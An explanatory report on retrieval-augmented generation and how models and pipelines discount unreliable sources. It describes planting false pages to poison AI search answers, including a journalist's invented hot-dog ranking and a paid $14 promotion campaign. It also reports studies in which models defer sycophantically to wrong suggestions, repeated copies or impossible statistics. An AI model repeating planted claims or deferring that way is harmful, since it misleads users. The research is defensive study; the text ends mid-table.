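# Discounting unreliable sources: by the language model or by the retrieval pipeline

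## How a system answers from retrieved sources, and where bad ones can be stopped

A language model working alone answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection or the web and places them in the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. ChatGPT's web search and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results both work this way. RAG lets a model answer questions about events after its training or about things recorded only in a private archive, but anyone who can get a page into the collection has a chance of changing the answer. Designers can let the answering model decide how much weight each passage deserves (model-side judgment), or they can have the surrounding software remove, demote, label or check passages before the model reads them (pipeline-side filtering).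 It is often hard to tell from outside which of the two discounted a source.

A test from February 2026 shows why. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He made up a championship in South Dakota, ranked himself first, and filled the lower places with invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to it. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a podcast interview. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reportedly did not. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes that part of Germain's BBC article in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. The title is slightly inaccurate, because a page that appears in answers within a day almost certainly came from live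 search, and new pages take much longer to reach a model through training.

Claude may have done better because its search never fetched the page, because a filter dropped it, or because the model read it and treated it as a joke. Some of the other chatbots noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying the article was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

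In a retest for eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026), ChatGPT had stopped using the page by 23 February, and Gemini called it satirical. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because the BBC had by then published Germain's account of the hoax, and a system that can retrieve the hoax can also retrieve the account. In the same BBC article, Germain also admitted inventing a list of traffic cops who excel at hula-hooping. Google's AI Overview was still repeating that list when Germain's interviewer looked it up during the podcast.

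### From web page to answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages. Five steps are enough to follow a bad page through the system: collection, retrieval, reranking, model input and answer.

The collection is everything the system can draw on. A search engine's collection is an index of crawled pages, while a law firm's might be a few thousand documents. Software cuts each document into passages and stores them in searchable form. Defences at this step control what enters the collection. An allowlist admits only approved websites. A provenance check tests where a document came from and whether anyone has altered it. Germain's page would have passed this check because it was an article by Thomas Germain on his own website.

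Spam rules act partly at this stage and partly on ranking. On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, its fuller AI search interface, so a site that violates the policies may rank lower in both or disappear from them. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update added no new rules and that Google's enforcement has tended to trail its policies. In May 2024 Google was enforcing its March 2024 rule against exploiting a host site's reputation only manually, and it was still developing automated detection through 2025.

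Deleting a page from the web does not immediately remove it from the collection. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles on test topics, some of them invented, and tracked ten AI-search platforms through April 2026. They deleted the articles after eleven days, but Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, kept citing those about an invented concept for the remaining four days of the test.

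Retrieval then picks out the passages that best match the question, often after the system has reworded it as a search query. Matching measures relevance, not accuracy, so a false passage can match well. Germain also had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search-trend data for his topic is a flat line, which made the topic easy to dominate. The experiments by Liu and colleagues partly support the idea that a lack of competition helps. For a concept with no earlier trace on the web, eight of the ten platforms cited the planted articles within seven days, while only three did so for an opinion topic with plenty of existing discussion. But only three cited the articles about an invented product, which nobody had written about before either, so a lack of competition cannot be the whole explanation.

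The site hosting a page also affects how quickly the page influences AI search. In five matched comparisons, Liu and colleagues put one article on a site that AI search often cites and a matching one on a site that it rarely or never cites. The often-cited site produced the first visible effect every time, and a self-hosted WordPress blog received no citations for a week, even after 40 posts. Germain, however, succeeded within a day using a personal website. His being a known journalist may have helped his site, but nobody has tested this. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace him with a rival page, the chatbot she was trying to fool kept naming Germain as champion. Germain guesses that the BBC article and a few blog posts had strengthened his version in search by repeating it, even though the BBC article called it false.

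Reranking gives the retrieved passages a second score and passes on only the top few. Designers can include the publisher's reliability rating in that score, or drop passages that look planted, for instance because they disagree with the rest. Checking for disagreement requires other passages to compare with, and there were none for the hot-dog question.

The remaining passages go into the model's input. At this stage the software can label each passage with details such as its publisher, date or a reliability grade, add an instruction to prefer certain kinds of source, or give the model each passage separately and combine the results later.

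The model then writes the answer and has to do any discounting that the earlier steps did not. A separate claim verification module can check the draft's statements against other evidence before anyone sees it.

A system can cite an article without using its content in the answer. Liu and colleagues wrote markers (odd phrases and made-up figures that appeared nowhere else) into their articles and counted how often answers reproduced them. For the invented concept, counting from the day each platform first cited an article, Doubao cited the articles in 86% of responses and reproduced a marker in 66%. Google's AI search cited them in 45% and reproduced a marker in 6%. Perplexity cited them in 37% of its 35 responses and never reproduced a marker, so its system left out the invented details at some point between fetching the page and writing the text. It may have discounted the articles, or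 it may just tend to write short answers, and the output would look the same in either case. An answer can also adopt the gist of a page without reproducing its markers.

*GEO-Flag* (2026), a paper on detecting pages written to attract AI citations, points out that a single synthesized answer shows readers less of where its claims came from than a results page, where rival links appear side by side.

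Research is spread unevenly across the steps. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that begin by adding something to the collection. Of the 56 defence papers, four deal with that step, 12 with retrieval (including reranking) and 21 with what happens after retrieval. The other 19 are about keeping private documents private. Most published defences against false content are therefore designed for bad text that is already in the collection. These counts cover only papers, and search companies do a great deal of spam-fighting that they never write papers about.

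### What can be wrong with a source

Source credibility is how far readers can rely on a publisher or author, whatever a given passage says. Plausibility is how likely a claim is to be true, whoever makes it. Under the Admiralty Code, which NATO uses, military intelligence analysts grade the source from A to F and, separately, the information from 1 to 6. Germain's page would get a good grade for its source, since a BBC reporter is a better source than most, and a poor one for its information, since the claim is silly. Much of the web would get an F for its source, which means that nobody can yet judge it.

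A system that relies on credibility alone will pass on a good newspaper's mistakes, while one that relies on plausibility alone will favour lies that fit the information the model already holds and reject surprising truths. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5, were near chance at judging either.

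A credibility rating usually covers a whole website, but on many websites anyone can post. Liu and colleagues looked at the ten domains that each AI-search platform cited most and found that, on average, about eight of the ten accepted posts from ordinary users. A high rating for YouTube or Reddit is therefore very weak evidence that a particular person posting there is reliable.

Bad passages also differ in how they became bad. Some contain honest errors, or harmless text that software misreads. For example, eDiscovery Today traces a false claim Gemini made in 2025 to a *Glamour* article in which Ariana Grande had reportedly joked to Lady Gaga about their ages. Comparing sources catches many such mistakes, because two careless writers seldom make the same one.

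Partisan and low-quality material is slanted in a particular direction. A typical example is a company blog post that ranks the company above its competitors. In May 2025, search practitioners were reporting that AI Overviews cited such lists as authorities, according to PPC Land. Viral rumours are similar. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found in August that several chatbots repeated false claims then circulating online, both before and after it had written about them. Because many pages share the same error, comparing sources may show broad agreement on something false.

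A planted passage is written so that the system will retrieve it and change its answer. Vendors sell this service as generative engine optimization (GEO), though much of GEO is ordinary marketing. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had put 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, and an hour later Doubao was citing one of them and repeating its made-up terms. This single purchase shows that an attacker needs no technical skill, but not how often such attacks work.

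Planted text is harder to deal with than careless journalism because its writer can choose the wording, the site and the number of copies, and revise them all after seeing the system's answers, as Germain did with his line about satire. A method's success against naturally occurring errors is therefore weak evidence that it will work against planted text.

Many cases fall between these kinds. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes how AI search picked up the fictional website of a real company, which made him think he had missed something major in his reporting. The firm was supposedly a multinational oil storage business, but the phone numbers listed for it online also belonged to a Houston baklava caterer and a Dallas-area taxi service. Even a careful reading of the website would not have revealed this without a second source.

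Scam shops exist to rob shoppers, whether or not their owners are targeting AI search. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about some 151 brands. Risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper away.

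### Letting bad evidence in and throwing good evidence out

A defence can admit a bad passage or discard a sound one, and a stricter setting usually admits fewer bad passages but discards more sound ones. It is easy to underestimate how many sound passages are lost. Suppose a filter examines 1,000 passages, of which 10 are bad, and removes nine of the bad ones and 5% of the sound ones. Since 5% of 990 is about 50, roughly 50 of the 59 or so passages it removes are sound.

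Whether this matters depends on how much other sound evidence there is. The answer does not change if other passages contain the same facts, but the system loses it if one of the 50 was the only account of, for example, a rare drug interaction. An attacker can also raise the proportion of bad passages. To change a single answer, the attacker needs bad passages only among the handful retrieved for that question, where they may make up half of what the model reads.

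The standard measures follow from these mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of sound passages that a filter wrongly removes, 5% in the example. Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Coverage is the share of questions the system can answer from the sources it may use, and it tends to fall as the rules get stricter. Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or conflicting. An attack success rate means little on its own, since a system that declined every question would score zero. It needs to be reported with the system's accuracy on ordinary questions and its abstention rate.

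The citation rate for planted articles also depends on which responses are counted. Liu and colleagues report that 63% of responses about the invented concept cited a planted article, but that figure covers only the days after each platform's first citation. Across all three topics, all ten platforms and the whole week, the rate is 17.5% of 1,004 responses. Both figures are correct, but a defence would look very different depending on which one it was tested against.

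Comparing results across papers is harder still. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking defences by their main reported results, because each study sets its own limit on what the attacker may plant and makes its own assumptions about what the attacker knows. They also found that few defences had been tested against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and shape the planted text to get past it.

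### How much weight each source deserves

Discounting means letting a doubtful passage affect the answer less than a reliable one would. Probability theory gives a standard for how much less, at least when the reliability of every source is known.

Take a question with two possible answers, X and Y, equally likely before anyone looks. One source that is right 90% of the time supports X, and three that are right 60% of the time support Y. Assume that the sources make their mistakes independently and are equally reliable whichever answer is true. If X is true, the good source was right and all three weaker ones were wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0576. If Y is true, the probability of the same pattern is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0216. Bayes' rule then gives

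P(X) = 0.0576 / (0.0576 + 0.0216) ≈ 73%.

A head count would have picked Y by three to one.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A source that is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds on its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), so the 90% source multiplies them by 9 and each 60% source by 1.5. Three 60% sources together multiply the odds by about 3.4, and it would take six to outweigh the 90% source.

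If the three sources copied one another, they count as one source with a factor of 1.5, and X rises to 86%.

In a second case, one source that is right 70% of the time supports X, and five that are right 65% of the time support Y. The table compares the full calculation with a count of the sources on each side and with a filter that drops every source below 70%.

| Evidence | Head count picks | Chance of X by Bayes' rule | Chance of X after the filter |
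|---|---|---|---|
| One 90% source for X, three independent 60% sources for Y | Y | 73% | 90% |
| The same, but the three copied one another | Y | 86% | 90% |
| One 70% source for X, five independent 65% sources for Y | Y | 10% | 70% |
| The same, but the five copied one another | Y | 56% | 70% |

In the third row, the filter gets the answer badly wrong because it discards five individually weak pieces of evidence that were decisive together. Ideal weighting cannot do worse than a cut-off on average, because a cut-off is a crude weighting that sets some weights to zero.

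But ideal weighting requires the right weights and information about which sources copied others. The last row differs from the one above it only in that the five sources are copies, and this changes the favoured answer from Y to X. Small errors in the reliability figures matter less. If the five independent sources were right only 60% of the time, the probability of X would still be just 24%.

Copying matters even more when there are many possible answers, because careless sources that work independently would rarely make the same mistake. Suppose the first case had eleven possible answers, all equally likely at the start, with each source's mistakes spread evenly over the ten wrong ones. If the three 60% sources that agree on Y are independent, they outweigh the 90% source, and the probability of X falls from the earlier 73% to about 3%. If the three copied one another, the probability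 of X is 79%. The blog posts about Germain's hot dogs are an extreme case of copying, since they all descend from a single page.

A planted page also makes the calculation wrong. Its author would have published it whichever answer was true, so it is no evidence for either. Its factor is 1, so it should get no weight, however good its site's record. If all five pages for Y in the third row were planted on a site with a 65% record, the correct figure for X would be 70%, which is what the crude filter gives. A cut-off can therefore give a better answer when someone has deliberately made the ratings wrong.

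### Three tests for a defence

No working system has the true reliability of its sources or a record of which sources copied from which. It has to estimate these or work without them, and a single accuracy score on one set of questions does not measure how well it does so. Three further questions help distinguish the mechanisms.

A method for discounting unreliable sources should be judged by how well it works on sources, subjects and attacks that its designers never saw. New sites appear every day, and ratings made last year don't cover a site registered last week. A detector that has learned the style of one attack may miss the next.

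When an answer is wrong, or a publisher complains that its pages have vanished from the results, someone has to find out which passages the system dropped or discounted and why. If a fixed rule made those decisions, the system can log them. Tracing them is harder when a language model weighs the passages, because it does so within one long computation, and the reasons it writes afterwards may not be the ones that affected the answer.

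*How does it fail?* A failing system might decline to answer, fall back on the model's own knowledge, or repeat the attacker's claim with a citation. An error in a site's rating affects every question for which that site would have appeared, whereas a model's misjudgment of one passage may affect only one answer. An adaptive attacker will look for whichever failure is easiest to cause, and in Germain's case adding one sentence was enough.

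## How models weigh named sources and repeated claims

Suppose a system retrieves a civil registry entry and a social media post that give different dates of birth for the same person. If no filter has removed either passage, the answering model has to pick a date. Unless it already has information about the person, it has to choose mainly by the names of the sources.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, recreated this situation with invented material so that the models couldn't settle the question from what they had learned in training. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one attribute at a time, such as a birth date or a headquarters location, to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions. They also invented the sources. Newspapers had typical American titles with made-up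 place names, government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of" a made-up town, social media users had handles such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals had common first and last names.

Each of the 13 models read two small tables that disagreed about one fact and chose between the two answers. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families, which date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are well behind the models of late 2026.

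The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to answer A when neither table named a source, then named the sources and measured the change:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

If naming the sources raises A from 50% to 62%, the model has a 12-point preference for A's source over B's. Subtracting the 50% cancels any preference for A unrelated to the sources. Showing every pair in both orders cancels any tendency to choose whichever table comes first.

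All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source, even when the named source was a random social media handle. Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. This is roughly the order a sensible person would use for birth dates and company headquarters, but it would work badly for subjects a government has reason to lie about.

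The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference for accounts with more followers is less reassuring because followers can be bought. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

Schuster and colleagues then asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference favoured the same source as its behaviour did, but more strongly. In 38, it favoured the other source. Asking a model which source it trusts is therefore an unreliable way to predict what it will do when passages conflict.

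Nothing in the tables showed which one was right, so declining to answer would have been reasonable, but most models rarely declined when offered the option. With no sources named, the probability of declining was 0.2% for OLMo-2 32B and 59% for Qwen2.5-32B, the most cautious model.

### When a weak source repeats itself

The ranking no longer held when the less credible claim appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues tested a government agency's claim against social media users' claims in three ways.

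| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

The models responded to how many times the text appeared. Adding a second account changed little unless it came with a second copy of the table, and most models favoured a repeated table with no source over a single table with a source. By the Bayesian standard set out earlier, a repeat from the same account should add nothing, and a second account should add something only if it got the fact independently. The models' small response to the single table with two names may be about right, since two accounts with identical tables have probably copied from each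 other or from someone else, but by the same reasoning their large response to two separate tables is wrong.

The researchers tried to correct the problem by instructing the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence their choice. The instruction moved the models back towards their original ranking, but in most cases not far enough to restore it.

Repetition also affects models that judge news claims. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on false claims accompanied by up to ten copied reports. With no report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. Copies moved them from "Unsure" to "True", so the effect does not depend on forcing a yes-or-no answer. In one condition, the researchers added a note explaining that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. Gemini Pro answered "Undetermined" 26 times, always when the note was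 present, which suggests that plainly stating the shared origin has some effect on it. But a working system would first have to discover that shared origin, and the experiment did not test whether a model can do that.

An instruction to count copies only once can also weaken evidence that is not a copy, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). Earlier research that the paper cites put the loss from statements about sources at 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale, or roughly 4% to 11% off the odds, which is small if the instruction works.

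Schuster and colleagues had more success with further training. They took two copies of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, and froze one as the "teacher". They gave the teacher each pair of conflicting tables without repetition, and gave the other copy, the "student", the same pair both with and without a repeated table. In both cases, they trained the student to bring its answer probabilities closer to the teacher's, so it learned to answer as though no table had been repeated. Finally, they trained it only on the pairs without repetition, to preserve its original preferences.

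Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to about 9.6, in a comparison between government and unnamed sources. The model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original size. When government sources were compared with social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3% and the preference for government rose slightly. Training had used only newspapers and private individuals, so its effect carried over to two types of source it had not included.

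The test also used the same kind of table, two-way choice and word-for-word repetition as the training, whereas someone planting text would reword each copy. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would also have worked in their simple setting, and that they don't know whether the method transfers to realistic collections. The student learned only to ignore extra copies. The training did not teach it the harder skill of recognizing when two sources have established the same fact separately and so deserve more weight.

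### When the prompt states how reliable a source is

A system can supply a reliability figure with each passage so that the model doesn't have to guess reliability from the source's name. This only helps if the model uses the figure.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They added a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X", where X was always wrong. They measured how often each model switched to X on questions it had answered correctly without the sentence.

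| Model | Source "correct 20%" | Source "correct 50%" | Source "correct 90%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

How often Gemma followed the source depended strongly on the source's stated record. Qwen followed it about a quarter of the time whatever the record, and GPT-5.4 followed it less often, at a rate that varied only slightly more. All four models followed "a subject expert" more often than a source with a stated 90% record. Gemma followed this unnamed expert, who had no stated record, on 66% of questions, and GPT-5.4 did so on 17%. This is a problem for anyone hoping to steer models with stated records, because anybody writing a web page can include "experts say".

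The source in this test was always wrong, so a model that ignored it would have scored best, and GPT-5.4's position at the top of the table doesn't show that it weighs sources best. Suppose a model answering a question with ten options gives 50% to A and 10% to X, and a source then names X. Suppose also that when such a source is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong options. If the source is right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule raises X to 90%, and the model should switch to X. At 50% reliability it should still switch, since X rises to 50% and A falls to 28%. At 20% it should stay with A. If the model had started with 90% on A and the rest spread evenly, a source that is right 90% of the time would leave A and X exactly tied.

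Gemma's behaviour is not obviously a fault. The models had answered only about half the questions correctly on their own, and their accuracy rose to 85% when the expert named the right option. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that whether a model gains from consulting a source depends on the model's own competence as well as the source's reliability, so a rule based only on the source cannot be best for models of differing competence. Ravikiran and Vohra do not claim that deference was irrational. They also allowed no written reasoning before the answer and did not report how often a model switched to X after an irrelevant sentence, so some of the smaller percentages may be noise.

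Newer models do seem to use a source's stated accuracy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. Part of the contrast with GPT-5.4 may come from how the wrong answers were chosen. Ravikiran and Vohra picked theirs at random, whereas Shapira and colleagues used the wrong option that another model found most plausible, which is easier to accept than a random one.

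They also measured how far models moved towards sources that the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. On half of these questions, the model had started out wrong and the source was right. Opus 5 adopted the source's answer 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98% of the time. When the suggestion came from the user instead, the figures were 21% and 78%. Opus 5 is much less likely than Sonnet 5 to adopt a suggested answer, whether that answer is wrong or right.

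Instructions meant to stop models from deferring to users also lowered their use of reliable sources. In two small open-weight models, the researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights that most supported deference to users. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources.

### Checking the response against Bayes' rule

How often a model switches answers is only a rough measure of how much weight it gives a source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measures that weight directly. The researchers asked small reasoning models the same four-option question up to 500 times with no hint, then again after a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". The change in the share of answers choosing X shows how much the hint multiplied the odds of the model choosing X.

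The multipliers given here are the paper's average changes in log-odds, converted back to odds. A professor's opinion multiplied the odds on X by about 47 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 31 in Gemma 4 E2B. For "my dog", the multipliers were 11 and 8. The dog would have to be correct about 79% of the time to justify a multiplier of 11.

For a source with a stated accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the correct multiplier. If X is the right answer, a source with accuracy *r* names it with probability *r*. If some other option is right, the source errs with probability 1 − *r* and picks X a third of those times. The odds on X should therefore be multiplied by

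*r* ÷ ((1 − *r*)/3) = 3*r*/(1 − *r*).

A source that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its multiplier is 1 and it should have no effect. If a source is right less than 25% of the time, its choice of X is evidence against X.

| Stated accuracy | Correct multiplier | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18 | 5.0 |
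| 75% | 9 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 6.8 |

Qwen gave the 95% source almost exactly the right weight but gave less accurate sources far too much. Gemma hardly used the stated accuracy, so it gave bad sources too much weight and good ones too little. Even a source that the prompt described as never correct raised the share of answers choosing X from about 49% to 79% in Qwen and 73% in Gemma. Yet the odds on X fell sharply in both models when a professor said directly that the answer was *not* X. The failure seems to lie in inferring that a choice is wrong because its source is always wrong.

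In Ravikiran and Vohra's test, a larger Gemma model responded strongly to stated reliability, while the larger Qwen model did not respond at all. Among the small models, Qwen responded more. A model's family is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a reliability score.

Guo and colleagues then described the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model. The odds on X still rose by about half in both models, but the results varied widely between questions, and on some the models moved away from X.

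They also put hints inside a mock excerpt from a web Q&A page, which is close to what a RAG system does. The dog's opinion then influenced Gemma more, and its multiplier rose from about 7 to 24. Adding a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer lowered the multiplier to about 5, which still left the dog with considerable influence.

These models have two or three billion parameters, and repeating the experiment on large ones would be expensive. The exact multipliers probably do not apply to the models behind commercial search, but the method would. It is a better test than a switching rate because it can detect too little trust as well as too much.

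### Well-known news brands

With real publishers, a model can also draw on what it learned about them in training. Liao and Cao (2026) studied this in *Brand-as-Memory* using vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles and changed only the masthead. They asked each model whether the news source was credible and trustworthy, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No".

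Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model studied, rated *The New York Times* the most credible of eight outlets and the *National Enquirer* the least. Its ranking closely matched that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This is an easy test because most of the outlets are clearly reputable or clearly not, and with only eight of them, the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1. The model's one notable mistake was rating the *Daily Mail* as mildly credible, although Media Bias/Fact Check gives it a low grade.

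The researchers next wrote two versions of each article using the same facts. One cited named people and public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. Changing the masthead from a reputable outlet to a tabloid had about 1.8 times as much effect on the model's answer as changing the writing. The model still treated sensational articles as credible when they carried a reputable masthead, but not well-sourced articles under a tabloid masthead.

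Liao and Cao regard this as misplaced deference to the brand. Their case is weaker than it looks, because the question was about the news *source*, and one bad article doesn't make a reputable newspaper unreliable. It would be more worrying if the masthead also outweighed the text when the model had to decide whether a particular claim was true. The model could certainly tell the two versions apart, since when asked whether the article cited specific sources or records, its answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the masthead.

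Telling the model to judge the article's evidence and disregard the outlet reduced the brand effect, the difference in scores between reputable and tabloid mastheads, by 89%. The ratio of brand effect to content effect fell from 1.79 to 0.05, and sensational articles from reputable outlets now scored well below zero.

This result is in tension with *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which reports that source preferences in text models can completely override content and that simple prompts often fail to remove them. It also contrasts with the partial success of the instructions about repetition and untrusted excerpts. These differences may be partly because Liao and Cao tested their instruction on only one model and one yes-or-no question. Their task was also arguably easier, because the model had to ignore a label, whereas a model warned about an untrusted excerpt has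 to avoid adopting an answer it has just read.

Removing the brand effect would not always help, because most of what the model had learned about these outlets was correct. Without that knowledge, the model has to rely on how well sourced an article appears to be, and an attacker can easily invent named officials and public records.

### Sources the model has never seen

Models can judge unfamiliar sources to some extent. The registries and newspapers in Schuster and colleagues' experiment were fictional, yet nearly all the models ranked them in a sensible order. A model can at least tell a town registry from an anonymous account, whereas an allowlist excludes all new sites.

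Results from Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that this ability is coarse. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that one of 132 real news sites gave a different number, and measured how far its answer moved. When two sites differed in reliability, the answer moved further for the more reliable one in only 51% or 52% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Presenting the claim as a retrieved snippet made no real difference in the two models they tested this way. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth but no better at favouring reliable sites.

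Differences between the two experiments may explain the gap. Schuster and colleagues' models had no prior answer about the fictional facts and saw two rival sources side by side, so even a slight preference could decide the answer. In the news-site experiment, a single source contradicted a number that the model had just given. The sites were also all news publishers, so the models could not rely on the easy distinction between an institution and a stranger. Ignorance of the sites is only part of the problem. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site first, the ratings correlated moderately with professional ones (0.41), but the models made only partial use of them.

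How much a source's identity counts also depends heavily on the model. Across the seven vision-language models that Liao and Cao tested, the masthead's effect ranged from less than half to more than three times that of the article's content. A company that replaces its answering model may therefore unintentionally change how its system treats every publisher.

Attackers can easily exploit the models' expectations because those expectations extend to new sources. The models favoured the "Civil Registry" of a fictional town solely because of its name, and anyone can give a website a name like that. An attacker who cannot pass for an institution can publish a claim twice, which was enough to make all 13 of Schuster and colleagues' models favour it over the government source's claim.

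## Models that spot a false claim and still rely on it

A source's name and the number of times a claim appears are only indirect evidence of whether the claim is true. Sometimes the passage itself contains an error that a careful reader could find, such as a statistic that the study being described could not have produced. Models often find such errors when asked to, but then rely on the same passage when answering a different question. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, models made only partial use of their own ratings of news sites, which is a mild case of this problem.

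### An impossible statistic in a workplace thread

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open-weight Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Each model read a simulated workplace thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave its own estimate. In one scenario, the number was the share of customers a start-up keeps. The sources were a senior partner, an investment bank, one of the start-up's customers and an in-house analyst, and the researchers varied the analyst's message. The other two scenarios were about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county.

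In the plainest version, the analyst gave only an estimate of 75%. Other versions added a sensible description of the method, which used 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts. Some of these also gave a 95% confidence interval, either a valid one (72% to 78%) or an impossible one (74.97% to 75.03%).

The analyst's interval is impossibly narrow for a sample of 2,400 accounts. For a proportion of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.88 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times narrower, which would require about eight million accounts.

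The flaws in the other scenarios are harder to see. The advertising analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so the test can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The disease analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such data at about 0.75, but they also mention published values of up to about 0.87, so 0.97 is better described as "very implausible" than "impossible".

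They measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's estimate and c is the average of the other three estimates. The SPI is 0 if the model gives that average and 1 if it gives the analyst's figure. In one disease thread, the analyst estimated a prevalence of 10.5%, while the others gave 2.5%, 3.0% and 2.8%, an average of 2.77%. Opus 4.5 answered 8.5%, so its SPI was (8.5 − 2.77) / (10.5 − 2.77) = 0.74, even though the analyst's message contained the 0.97 correlation.

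When Pradhan and Goley showed each model the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models found some of these flaws. All six explained the confidence interval error at least 95% of the time. Five usually caught the correlation error, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model caught the p-value error in more than 23% of reviews. The researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw, because the models also criticized every valid claim they saw.

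This ability made little difference in the thread. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, Opus 4.5 had an average SPI of 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. The difference was largest for GPT-5.4, which averaged 0.58 and 0.48. Most of the analyst's influence came from the description of the method. Valid statistics increased that influence further, and impossible ones increased it by about 74% as much.

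When the analyst described a technical method that didn't suit the question, the message had little more influence than a bare claim. Disclosing a conflict of interest, such as an ad agency's hope of a bigger contract, changed the SPI by only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.45 for adding the method and valid statistics to a bare claim.

The 74% figure is an average over three quite different scenarios. Pradhan and Goley also calculated how much of the four sources' total influence on the estimate came from the analyst. Equal weighting would give 25%. The table shows the analyst's share for three of the models in two scenarios.

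| Scenario and model | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics | Flaw identified in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 100% |
| Customers, Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 100% |
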